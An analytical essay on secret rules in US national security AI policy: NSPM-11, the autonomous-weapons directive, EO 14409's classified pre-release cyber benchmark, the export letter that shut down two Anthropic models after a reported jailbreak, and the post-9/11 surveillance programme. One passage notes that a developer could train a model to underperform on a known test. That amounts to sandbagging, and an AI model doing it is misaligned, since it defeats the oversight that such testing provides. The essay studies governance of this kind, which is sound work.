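| Strategy for AI risk management and assurance | Director of National Intelligence, Defense Secretary and NSA director | 3 October | After White House review |
| Standard methods for testing AI systems | Defense Secretary, through the NSA director, and Director of National Intelligence | 3 October | "Where appropriate", after White House review |

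The memorandum has one sentence on the annex, which is to "address sensitive national security issues". That sentence doesn't specify which issues, so the public knows less about this annex than about Biden's. Biden's annex existed when he issued NSM-25, while Trump's was only planned. The White House fact sheet mentions the weapons update and the vendor rule but leaves out the annex, so anyone who relied on the fact sheet would not have known that a classified annex was planned.

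The public text of NSPM-11 does not require anyone to report to Congress. The new governance policy must include "reporting requirements", but the memorandum does not specify who would receive the reports. The main progress reports under Biden's NSM-25 also went to the President, so this is less of a change than it appears. But Congress lost the instruction to describe AI waivers in the privacy reports it already received. It still has some sources of information of its own, such as a statute that requires notice when the Defense Department waives its weapons-autonomy rules.

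### What has appeared since September

All three September documents had the status *no public record found* in early December 2026, going by news coverage and expert commentary. This is provisional, since an agency can post a policy on its own website without a reporter noticing. A document with this status may be late, secret or just hard to find. We would need a statement from someone in a position to know before calling it *not issued*, and an official acknowledgement, a leak or a later document that cites it before calling it *issued but secret*.

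Guesses about Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons, are better grounded because earlier versions are public. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the first in November 2012, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists the most recent update as January 2023. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets testing requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and requires that people be able to intervene if one starts to behave in unintended ways.

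The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* presented the 2023 version of the directive as a sign of the department's commitment to transparency. Michael Horowitz, the official who led the update, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", according to Inside Defense. If the department revised the directive in 2026 and publicised the revision as it did in 2023, people would probably have heard about it.

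Horowitz, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, would have been among the people most likely to notice a new directive. On 14 October, nearly six weeks after the deadline, the Council published *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, which he wrote with Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University. It links to the existing directive and mentions no new one. A December report by Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, doesn't mention a new directive either, but this is much weaker evidence because the article is about a different subject. It describes a leaked memo on a planned military command for drones and robots, which the department wants in initial operation by 1 October 2027. Planning for autonomous weapons is therefore well under way, although it is unclear what has happened to the rules.

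The update could change which systems the rules cover. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another think tank, would go further and treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps that ends in a strike, as a weapon system. Horowitz and Kahn define weapon systems more narrowly. They point out that software that recommends targets to a commander is not a weapon system, because people decide whether to act on the recommendation and then pass the target to whoever operates the weapon. Their example is the Maven Smart System, which the American military has used in Operation Epic Fury.

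This dispute affects how many of the rules the public can see. Under Horowitz and Kahn's definition, software that recommends targets falls outside the weapons directive. Biden's framework covered some of this software through its limit on casualty estimates and probably through its rules for high-impact uses. Now that the framework is gone, the main rules for such software would be in the new governance policy or the annex, and no public record of either has turned up.

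Because the 2023 text is public, anyone can also compare officials' statements with it. A Defense Department official told the news outlet NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator has always been "in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. But the directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it allows weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The official may have meant that a person always decides to use the weapon.

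Officials may not follow a rule even when it is published. According to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026), GAO reported in October 2026 that the Defense Department was building AI weapons and other projects that did not always closely follow its own AI guidelines. But the public could make sense of that finding because the guidelines are known outside the department.

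It is harder to predict whether the governance policy for AI in national security systems will be public. The White House budget office usually publishes its guidance, but its co-author on this policy, the Committee on National Security Systems, restricts some of its documents. NSPM-11 calls for neither publication nor secrecy. It does call for the policy to be consistent, "to the extent appropriate," with M-25-21, the budget office's 2025 guidance for other federal systems, which has its own high-impact uses and minimum risk practices. A policy close to M-25-21 would restore much of what Biden's framework required, but the qualifier allows the drafters to depart from it, and nobody can tell from the memorandum how far they will.

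Public silence about the secret annex is almost no evidence of whether it exists, because there would probably be silence either way. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that officials issued each document on time. If a new public directive had a 90 percent chance of appearing in commentary by now, its absence lowers the probability that it was issued to about 9 percent. If a secret annex had only a 5 percent chance of leaving a public trace, the same silence lowers the probability from 50 percent to about 49. These inputs are made up, but any plausible ones would leave a wide gap between the two results.

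NSPM-11 requires the annex and the update to the weapons directive in separate clauses, although both were due on the same day and some commentary conflates them. It does not say that the annex will deal with weapons. An annex would not satisfy the order to update the directive, and a public revision of the directive would not show that the annex exists. An annex could contain exceptions to the directive's rules, which would make the public version misleading on its own, but there is no evidence that this one does.

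It is also unclear which rules agencies had to follow over the summer. Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on 5 June, three months before the replacement policy was due. Read broadly, "associated guidance" includes the rules that each agency had written for itself under NSM-25 as well as the framework. But another clause requires agencies to update their policies after the new guidance comes out, which suggests that their existing policies remained in place until then. This narrower reading seems more likely, since the broad one would have left agencies with very little guidance. Agencies may have received private instructions that settled the question.

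### Continuity, assurance or fewer safeguards

Early readers of NSPM-11 disagreed about how much it had changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. The most critical reading came from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, whose *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that Trump removed a framework with concrete safeguards and provided no equivalent.

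EPIC is right about the public text. Seven of the nine banned uses have no specific counterpart in NSPM-11, and it omits the steps agencies had to complete before using a high-impact system. EPIC gives less weight to the order to write a new governance policy, which could restore many of those steps. Its claim that most of the memorandum conflicts with civil liberties also seems too strong, because much of the text deals with computing facilities, hiring, training and procurement, which could also serve a careful programme.

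EPIC also objects that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", when the Constitution and privacy law protect many noncitizens too. The memorandum uses that phrase twice, but it separately requires AI use to be consistent with the Constitution, without limiting this to citizens. A President also cannot take away a legal right by not mentioning the people who hold it. The more realistic risk is that officials writing the detailed rules will follow the phrase and give noncitizens less attention.

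Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, give two more favourable assessments, written separately. Horowitz sees more continuity than change. Both presidents wanted humans in the chain of command to remain responsible for what AI does, and in his view an update to the weapons directive was coming anyway. (He quotes NSPM-11 as saying that Biden's memorandum "burdened American AI adoption". The phrase is from the fact sheet, though the memorandum makes a similar complaint about "undue bureaucracy".)

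The texts support this more than the White House's rhetoric would suggest. Both memoranda leave weapons to Directive 3000.09 and call for testing and a choice of vendors for agencies. Their clauses denying enforceable rights are nearly identical. But Horowitz is comparing general principles, which carried over much more fully than the procedures did. An official who read only NSPM-11 would know that commanders are accountable for an AI system, but not whether they had to test it on different groups of people or record why they skipped a check.

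Horowitz doubts the administration will carry out the accountability provisions, and he thinks such a framework works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks. The White House describes the chain of command as running from the American people through the President to the soldier. Voters can exercise only weak control through that chain if they cannot read the annex or find the governance policy.

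Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, sees the memorandum as an attempt to manage dependence on technology that the government cannot build or easily replace. In his view, the government speeds up adoption while developing the means to check what it buys, such as standard tests and a dedicated test range, both of which NSPM-11 orders. Nguyen takes the standard to mean that a system is tested before deployment, monitored while it runs and cut off the moment it goes wrong. This is sensible but more demanding than the text, which does not say that testing must come before deployment and requires only "corrective action as needed".

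Nguyen also contrasts Trump's in-house testing with Biden's reliance on a civilian standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The contrast is partly right. NSM-25 made an institute within NIST the main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing, whereas Trump created a classified test in a separate order, EO 14409. But NSM-25 expressly left agencies to evaluate the AI they planned to use for national security, and it directed the NSA to develop classified cyber tests. On this point, Horowitz's case for continuity is stronger than Nguyen's case for change.

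Nguyen's most useful proposal is for Congress to write the memorandum's ban on unlawful surveillance into statute, along with the assurance rules and the revised weapons directive. The memorandum doesn't settle who decides what is lawful. A President can also rescind a memorandum alone, as Trump did with NSM-25, while repealing a statute takes an act of Congress. But a statute that copied the ban on "unlawful" surveillance would add little unless Congress specified which surveillance it meant.

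Congress had begun to act. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. In July, the Arms Control Association reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). By October the Senate's draft contained dozens of pages on the subject, which Horowitz and Kahn criticised as micro-level regulation based partly on confusion about what an autonomous weapon is. A revised Directive 3000.09 might have cleared up some of that confusion. Nguyen had wanted Congress to codify the new version "once issued", but there was still no public version in early December.

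## Classified tests and private letters that reach AI companies

NSPM-11 and the memorandum it replaced give orders to officials. On 2 June 2026, three days before he signed NSPM-11, Trump issued EO 14409, which deals with private companies. Under the order, the government asks developers of the most capable AI models to let it examine those models before release. The test that decides which models qualify is classified. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent a private letter to one of those developers, Anthropic, which switched off its two newest models that night for all customers worldwide.

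### The review process in EO 14409

The order itself is public, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In section 3, Trump gave three departments 60 days to set up a review process: the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA, its cybersecurity agency). It has four steps:

1. Officials build a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a *covered frontier model*.
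2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building is covered. The NSA director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can help secure critical infrastructure.

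A benchmark of this kind might put a model on a simulated company network and record how far it can break in without help. The actual tests and the threshold are secret. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company is not guaranteed to learn why its model exceeded the threshold.

Taking part is voluntary. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. Just Security notes that this clause was added to the earlier draft. On the day Trump signed the order, Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that he had also shortened the government's window from 90 days to 30.

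Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, although news reports usually describe them as a period before public release. The order sets no limit on how long a model may stay with those partners before everyone else can use it, so a developer could follow the process exactly and still wait much longer than a month to release the model publicly.

The order also leaves the NSA director's role unclear. The director makes "such a determination", which could mean choosing the threshold, ruling on each model, or both. The order provides no appeal and doesn't require anyone to tell Congress or the public how many models the government has reviewed. It also doesn't define a covered frontier model, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out in July, but leaves the definition to the officials, who had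 until 1 August to produce it.

Covered status has some benefits for the public. In the same order, Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The aim is for defenders to find the holes in their own systems before attackers get the same model.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released its AI model Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, and it was offline by Friday evening. In *Emergency Pod*, a podcast interview recorded a few days later, Schneider (2026) traces this to a Thursday call in which Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, reportedly warned the administration about jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards).

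At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, the Commerce Department issued an *is-informed letter*, a private letter that tells a company that an export now needs a licence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable or Mythos models, wherever that person was. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The fullest public account is *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises companies on export rules.

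Anthropic said it had no way to block only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone late that night, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. The company also said the government had not given it specific details of the national security concern (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026). An American official then confirmed to Bloomberg Government that Commerce had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The public therefore learned of the letter mainly because Anthropic announced it, and a worldwide shutdown would have been hard to hide. If a letter had restricted one customer or one country and the company had kept quiet, outsiders might never have known.

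On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement, but only for Mythos 5. A third letter, dated 30 June, ended the requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). That article gives the duration as 18 days, while others give 19, which is correct if both the first and last days are included.

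Most of the letter looks more like a secret operation than a secret rule, since it dealt with one company, two products and a single situation, and lapsed when that situation was over. Its legal reasoning is more like a rule, because it could apply to anybody. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 statute that lets it put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. To apply these to Anthropic's customers, the department had to make two assumptions it had not made before.

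It apparently treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Earlier controls, which the Trump administration had stopped enforcing, covered only a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, even though the customer never receives a copy. Commerce had told companies in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website when Mayer Brown wrote, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access.

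A company that had read the statute, the regulations and the published opinions would thus have been wrong about its own legal position. This was a secret interpretation of a public law, like the one behind the phone records programme, but it was much smaller in scale and came to light far sooner. On 16 June Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official who had worked on AI controls, told Schneider that without reading the letter, it was hard to see how it regulated remote access. Two weeks later Mayer Brown could name the exact provisions.

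There is a reasonable case for the letter. A company had reported a way to unlock a model that could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks, and Mayer Brown accepts that officials had a factual basis for seeing a risk. Officials acted within about a day, and publishing the details of the jailbreak would have helped anyone who wanted to use it. But Commerce could have published its view that remote access is an export on Friday evening, without mentioning the jailbreak.

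### GPT-5.6 and the waiting room

On the same day as the second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced its next model, GPT-5.6, which it had already shown to the government. At the government's request, it released the model only to a "small group of trusted partners" whose participation it had disclosed to officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and told customers that the company had planned an open launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, collects these statements and cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

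OpenAI thus waited 12 days for an approval that section 3 of EO 14409 does not authorise officials to require, though another law might. The wait came between release to trusted partners and release to everyone else, a stage that EO 14409 leaves open-ended. OpenAI called the wait a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on the order's framework and a "repeatable process" for later models. That framework did not exist yet, so the GPT-5.6 case is evidence of how officials behaved without it, and perhaps of how they would use it.

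Officials have not published the criteria for choosing partners. Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, put the number of organisations with access at roughly 100 in early August (*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). She thinks this list may be the most consequential part of the process, because a company on it can use a more capable model than its competitors can buy. The Center for American Progress gives a blunter example, in which a President lets one party's national committee have the newest model before an election, but not the other's. The Center has no evidence that anything like this has happened, but it would be hard to rule out without published criteria or a published list.

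### A finished framework that stayed private

The government met its deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that on 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete but would not reveal its contents or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Policymakers had expected to read the framework because EO 14409 classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

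White House staff briefed invited companies on the document the next day. Microsoft was among them, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), and Nvidia also sent staff. Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Outsiders could not tell whether the "trusted partners" might include allied governments. The European Union declined to comment on this, and Britain did not respond.

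Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which cites several people briefed on that day's White House meetings. By their account:

- A covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- Open models are outside it. These are models that anyone can download and run.
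- During the 30 days, the model stays in high-security storage, only limited staff may use it, and logs record who does.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, with no single office in charge.

Some of this could change without the public knowing. Officials told the same companies they were considering extending the process to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. If they have since done so, a university lab that releases open models might now be subject to a framework it has never seen.

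Oversight is also harder when no single office is responsible. A committee that wanted to know why officials had held back a model would have to work out whom to ask, and each official could fairly reply that somebody else made the decision.

Groups that usually disagree about regulation criticized the framework. Fortune (2026) quoted Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stricter federal rules, as saying that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected the framework to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. It also reported that officials were declining to publish the framework but planned a public event that month to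 promote it.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). By early December, no public record of any particular review under it had been found. Developers released several more capable models that autumn, and the government may have examined all of them or none. The public cannot read the framework, even though nobody has claimed that it is classified.

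### What the September order and accord added

On 29 September Trump signed another executive order on AI, and he and the heads of six companies signed an accord on safety, but neither document made the review process clearer.

The White House described the order as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the government now prefers the new term in official documents. This makes oversight slightly harder, because anyone who searches government records for "artificial intelligence" may start to miss new ones.

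Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, and Trump posted the whole text on Truth Social, his social network. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor should check it again, and a committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure someone fixes the problems.

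Those reports go to the company's own board, and Mascellino mentions no duty to publish them or send them to the government. The accord isn't legally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The text leaves open the possibility of later laws or regulations, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

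In 2026 the administration published the full text of an accord whose promises no one can enforce, but kept private the framework that may determine when a model can go on sale. The accord is still of some use to outsiders, because reporters can ask a company whether it has hired its auditor. They do not yet know what the framework requires, so they cannot ask whether a company has followed it.

### Whether a voluntary scheme can impose a rule

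If companies are free to ignore EO 14409, it is fair to question whether the secrecy of parts of it matters. Only a binding standard can be a secret rule, and the order disclaims binding anyone. De Mooy, who is critical of the scheme, agrees that a President cannot create penalties or a licensing system by executive order without statutory authority. The Congressional Research Service worries about the opposite problem, that major developers might decline to take part and leave gaps in the government's coverage.

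The Center for American Progress replies that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". It argues that the letter to Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, and that OpenAI's decision two weeks later to hold back GPT-5.6 shows the threat worked. In June, McGuire told Schneider that the regime was "kind of mandatory". Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

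The think tank overstates part of its case when it calls the letter a stark contradiction of section 3(c). That clause covers only what section 3 authorises, and Commerce relied on export law. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. Trump could therefore disclaim licensing on 2 June and let Lutnick demand a licence on 12 June without breaking his own order, which suggests the disclaimer protects companies less than it appears to.

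The think tank also describes the administration as "punishing companies for not complying with its requests". The public record doesn't show that Anthropic had refused a request under EO 14409. No framework existed for it to refuse, and the trigger seems to have been a report of a jailbreak. Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Defense Department, which makes it harder to know what other companies should conclude from its treatment.

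Even so, a company can behave as though it had been threatened when it hasn't been. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer expects a month's delay to cost it $50 million and a letter like Anthropic's to cost it $1 billion. If taking part in the review would avoid the letter, the developer saves money on average by taking part whenever skipping it carries more than a 5 percent chance of receiving the letter. After June, no frontier developer could safely assume that the chance was zero. McGuire imagined the other companies wondering whether they would "inevitably" get a letter once someone found a problem.

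The best evidence would be a leading developer openly declining a review, but no such case is on record. The claim of de facto licensing would look much weaker if nothing happened to the developer, and would be hard to dispute if Commerce sent it a letter. For now, it seems that EO 14409 does not impose a rule by itself, but that the secret threshold and the threat of export controls together probably act as one for the few companies that can build such models. For a small developer with a weaker model, the scheme may really be voluntary, or irrelevant.

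The effects also reach people who had no choice in the matter. De Mooy points to universities, health systems and banks that had built services on Anthropic's models and discovered in June that the government could switch off the models without warning. One customer with employees in Canada sued.

### What a secret benchmark protects

The government has good reasons to keep the test itself secret. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to fail them while keeping the underlying skill. It could also spoil the test by accident, since published questions tend to end up in training data. A high score may then mean only that the model has seen the answers. A serious test of hacking may also contain working methods of attack. The argument for publishing rules allows an exception for details like these, which a target could exploit.

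The argument is weaker for the threshold, because the leading developers are best placed to game it and officials may share assessments with them. Everyone else has to guess the threshold, including small developers, customers and researchers, who are much less able to exploit it. It is also unclear which side of the threshold a company would want its model to fall on, since De Mooy suggests that developers may come to value being able to advertise that a model has completed the government's security review.

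She accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable and that some technical detail should stay classified. She then asks whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions.

| De Mooy's question | What the public knows | What she wants |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Cyber capability above a classified threshold; reportedly, closed models only | Published categories of capability, standard of evidence and decision process |
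| How long can review last, and what happens when time runs out? | Up to 30 days before release to partners; nothing about expiry | A maximum period, then release unless officials invoke a defined legal power |
| Who gets early access? | Developer and government choose together | Published criteria |
| How can a developer contest a decision? | The order provides no appeal | Written reasons, a way out of restriction and an appeal to another authority |
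| What will the public learn, and when? | The order requires no reports | Yearly statistics, unclassified summaries for Congress and prompt notice of restrictions |

Only the first question is about the content of the test. The government could answer the other four without helping anyone pass or fail the test, so fear of evasion can't explain why the whole framework is private. De Mooy asks for the criteria for choosing trusted partners, which wouldn't show attackers which organisations are still unprotected, as a list of the partners might.

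Her default of release at the deadline is riskier. If testers found something alarming on the twenty-ninth day, officials might have to improvise. They could still stop the release by invoking a legal power and stating the basis, and Commerce showed in June that it can produce a letter in about a day. The main effect of her rule would be to put the burden of acting on the government, whereas now a developer waits until someone says it may proceed.

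For the first question, she borrows a design from export control. For decades the government published the encryption key lengths and hardware performance levels at which products became subject to control, but kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, developers would learn from a *public screen* who will face review, and a *secret test* would then determine what happens to the model.

The obvious way to screen models is by the amount of computing used to train them. Biden's executive order on AI used a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. A developer can work out this number before training starts, so one planning a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations would know to expect a review. But a developer that trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, then improved its hacking skills with further training that used little computing, would stay under the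 American threshold even if its finished model was more dangerous. De Mooy recognises this and treats computing as only a first filter. She would add tests for dangerous capabilities, checks for major changes after training and a power to update the criteria.

That last power brings back some of the uncertainty the screen is supposed to remove, because officials could move the line while a model is in training. Their discretion would still be much narrower than it is now, especially if they had to publish each change. A description of the capabilities that matter, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help, would probably stay useful longer than a numerical threshold. It would also reveal little, since anyone who followed the news about AI in 2026 could guess that the government worries about such capabilities.

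Mayer Brown suggests something similar from the companies' perspective. It says Commerce could identify the technical features that concern it and list them in an existing category for newly controlled items, so that every developer would know which features were controlled. Commerce would then be using export control the way De Mooy describes, which it did not do in June.

### What government testers publish

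Developers would know what to expect from a public screen, but it wouldn't reveal what the testers found. In the United States, the body best placed to report those findings is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing group within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards body. Companies already gave the department access to their models. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreements with NIST, and in May 2026 Commerce announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

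Days after Trump signed EO 14409, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports of its model assessments. This claim needs some caution because De Mooy gives it a single sentence and doesn't quote an instruction. The change would not be a complete reversal, since the Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. But if the claim is right, the government closed its main public source of findings about these models in the same month that it ordered a classified one.

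Britain's equivalent of CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute, publishes findings from its tests, including those of AI models' hacking skills. CAISI's predecessor also published findings, and in November 2024 the two institutes released a joint report on their pre-release tests of a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Published results let outsiders look for mistakes in a test. If a setup error in the NSA's benchmark made a model look more capable than it was, the director might designate the model based on that result. The only outsiders able to object would be the developer and anyone else officials had chosen to show the results.

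The British institute's job is easier in that its findings don't decide whether a company may release a model, so companies have less to gain from cheating on its tests. The American review is also meant to happen while a model is still a commercial secret, which is a good reason to wait until release before publishing a result, as the two institutes did in 2024.

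## Surveillance directives: how secret legal authority came to light

Defenders of classified rules often argue that someone outside the executive branch, such as a committee chair or a judge, has seen them. The AI directives of 2026 are too recent to test this defense. The secret surveillance orders issued after the attacks of 11 September 2001 are a better test, because the government has since declassified much of the record, including whom it told about the orders and what those people did.

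### An order that most of its users could not read

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally requires officials to get an order from a special court before they intercept communications inside the United States for intelligence purposes. On 4 October 2001, President George W. Bush signed a secret memorandum that let the NSA do this without a court order. According to a working draft by the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009), the agency's internal watchdog, the NSA could collect the content of phone calls and internet messages if one party was probably in Afghanistan or involved in terrorism. It could also collect *metadata*, the records of who contacted whom and when, under much looser conditions.

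David Addington, the Vice President's counsel, drafted the memorandum. Michael Hayden, the NSA director, advised on what was technically possible but did not bring in his own general counsel or meet any Justice Department lawyers in the process. Attorney General John Ashcroft approved the memorandum's "form and legality" on the day he first learned of the programme, according to the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), a joint review by the inspectors general of five agencies.

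This was a secret rule, since it set the standard for whose messages the NSA could intercept, and most of the people who applied it could not read it either. Even the official who approved targets for interception had to rely on answers from NSA lawyers. An internal investigation found that this lack of access was a main cause of two early violations, and in March 2003 Hayden began sending a few managers letters that explained the rule. Staff may therefore get only a summary of a rule, which qualifies Pozen's argument that a rule can't stay very secret because somebody has to tell the staff.

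John Yoo, the only lawyer at the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) whom the White House had cleared for the programme, finished the legal opinion on 2 November 2001, four weeks after the order. His supervisor learned of Yoo's role only later, from the press. Yoo argued that FISA could not restrict the President's power to conduct searches for national security. He did not mention a clause in FISA that allows surveillance without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war. That clause suggests that Congress meant the law to apply in wartime. He also did not discuss *Youngstown*, the 1952 Supreme Court case that lawyers normally start from when a President and Congress claim the same power, and he described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately.

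The memorandum did have one safeguard that reformers often recommend, an expiry date. Bush had to renew it about every 45 days, and each renewal needed a fresh assessment of the terrorist threat. People who worked on these assessments called them the "scary memos". At first, the CIA analysts who wrote them did not know what they were for. The CIA director's chief of staff then added a paragraph, originally supplied by a senior White House official, stating that terrorists had the ability and intention to attack again. Later analysts knew the purpose and understood that Bush would probably renew the programme if they identified a threat.

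The President kept renewing the programme for more than five years. Rudesill proposes that secret laws should lapse after a few years, but this would probably fail in the same way if the officials who wanted a law could also renew it in secret.

### What the briefings achieved

White House officials and Hayden first briefed Congress on 25 October 2001, three weeks after Bush signed the order. They briefed four members, the senior Republican and Democrat on each intelligence committee. Two more senators knew by June 2002. The NSA gave about 49 briefings to members and their staff up to January 2007, 17 of them before the press revealed the programme in December 2005.

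The government told the surveillance court even less. Its presiding judge, Royce Lamberth, learned of the programme in January 2002, and his successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, in May. No other judge on the court knew until 2006, although the government was using information from the programme in ways that could affect applications they were reviewing.

Secrecy did not mean that hardly anyone knew. By January 2007, the NSA had cleared 3,033 people.

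| Where they worked | People cleared |
|---|---|
| NSA | 1,936 |
| FBI | 467 |
| CIA | 460 |
| Justice Department | 64 |
| Congress | 60 |
| Surveillance court | 14 |
| White House | 14 |
| Director of National Intelligence's office | 13 |
| Rest of the Defense Department | 5 |

Congress and the court together accounted for about 2 percent of the total. Hayden needed White House permission to tell anyone in either institution, or even the NSA's own inspector general.

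Hayden said he pushed for the briefings, let them run as long as members wanted, and never heard anyone suggest that the NSA should stop. The lack of objections does not show that members consented. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and, unable to consult his staff, could not properly evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it. A member in his position could hardly have noticed the clause missing from Yoo's opinion, because he would have had to get the opinion and ask a FISA lawyer to check it.

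Lawyers inside the government did find it once they had access. Yoo left in May 2003, and the White House cleared two replacements, Patrick Philbin and then Jack Goldsmith, the new head of OLC. By December they were telling the White House that the programme might not be able to continue in its current form, and on 6 March 2004 they said that certain activities had to stop.

On the afternoon of 10 March, the day before the authorisation was due to expire, Cheney and other officials briefed the Gang of Eight, which consists of the party leaders of both houses and the heads of the intelligence committees. They invited nobody from the Justice Department. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, later testified that the consensus at the meeting was to continue the surveillance. Three Democrats who attended, Rockefeller, Nancy Pelosi and Tom Daschle, denied this.

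That evening Gonzales and the President's chief of staff went to the hospital where Ashcroft was in intensive care and asked him to sign the renewal. He refused, and pointed out that his deputy, James Comey, was acting attorney general. The next morning Bush renewed the order on Gonzales's certification alone and added language asserting that his powers as commander in chief overrode FISA. Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, drafted resignation letters, and Mueller prepared to withdraw the FBI from the program. On 17 March Bush agreed to modify some activities and end others, including the bulk collection of internet metadata.

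In 29 months, no briefing of Congress is known to have changed the programme, whereas Goldsmith changed it within six months of taking office. This fits Pozen's view that who knows a secret can matter more than how many people know it. The lawyers had time, the text and the relevant training. They could also make a threat that the President feared, while a senator who resigned in protest could not have explained why.

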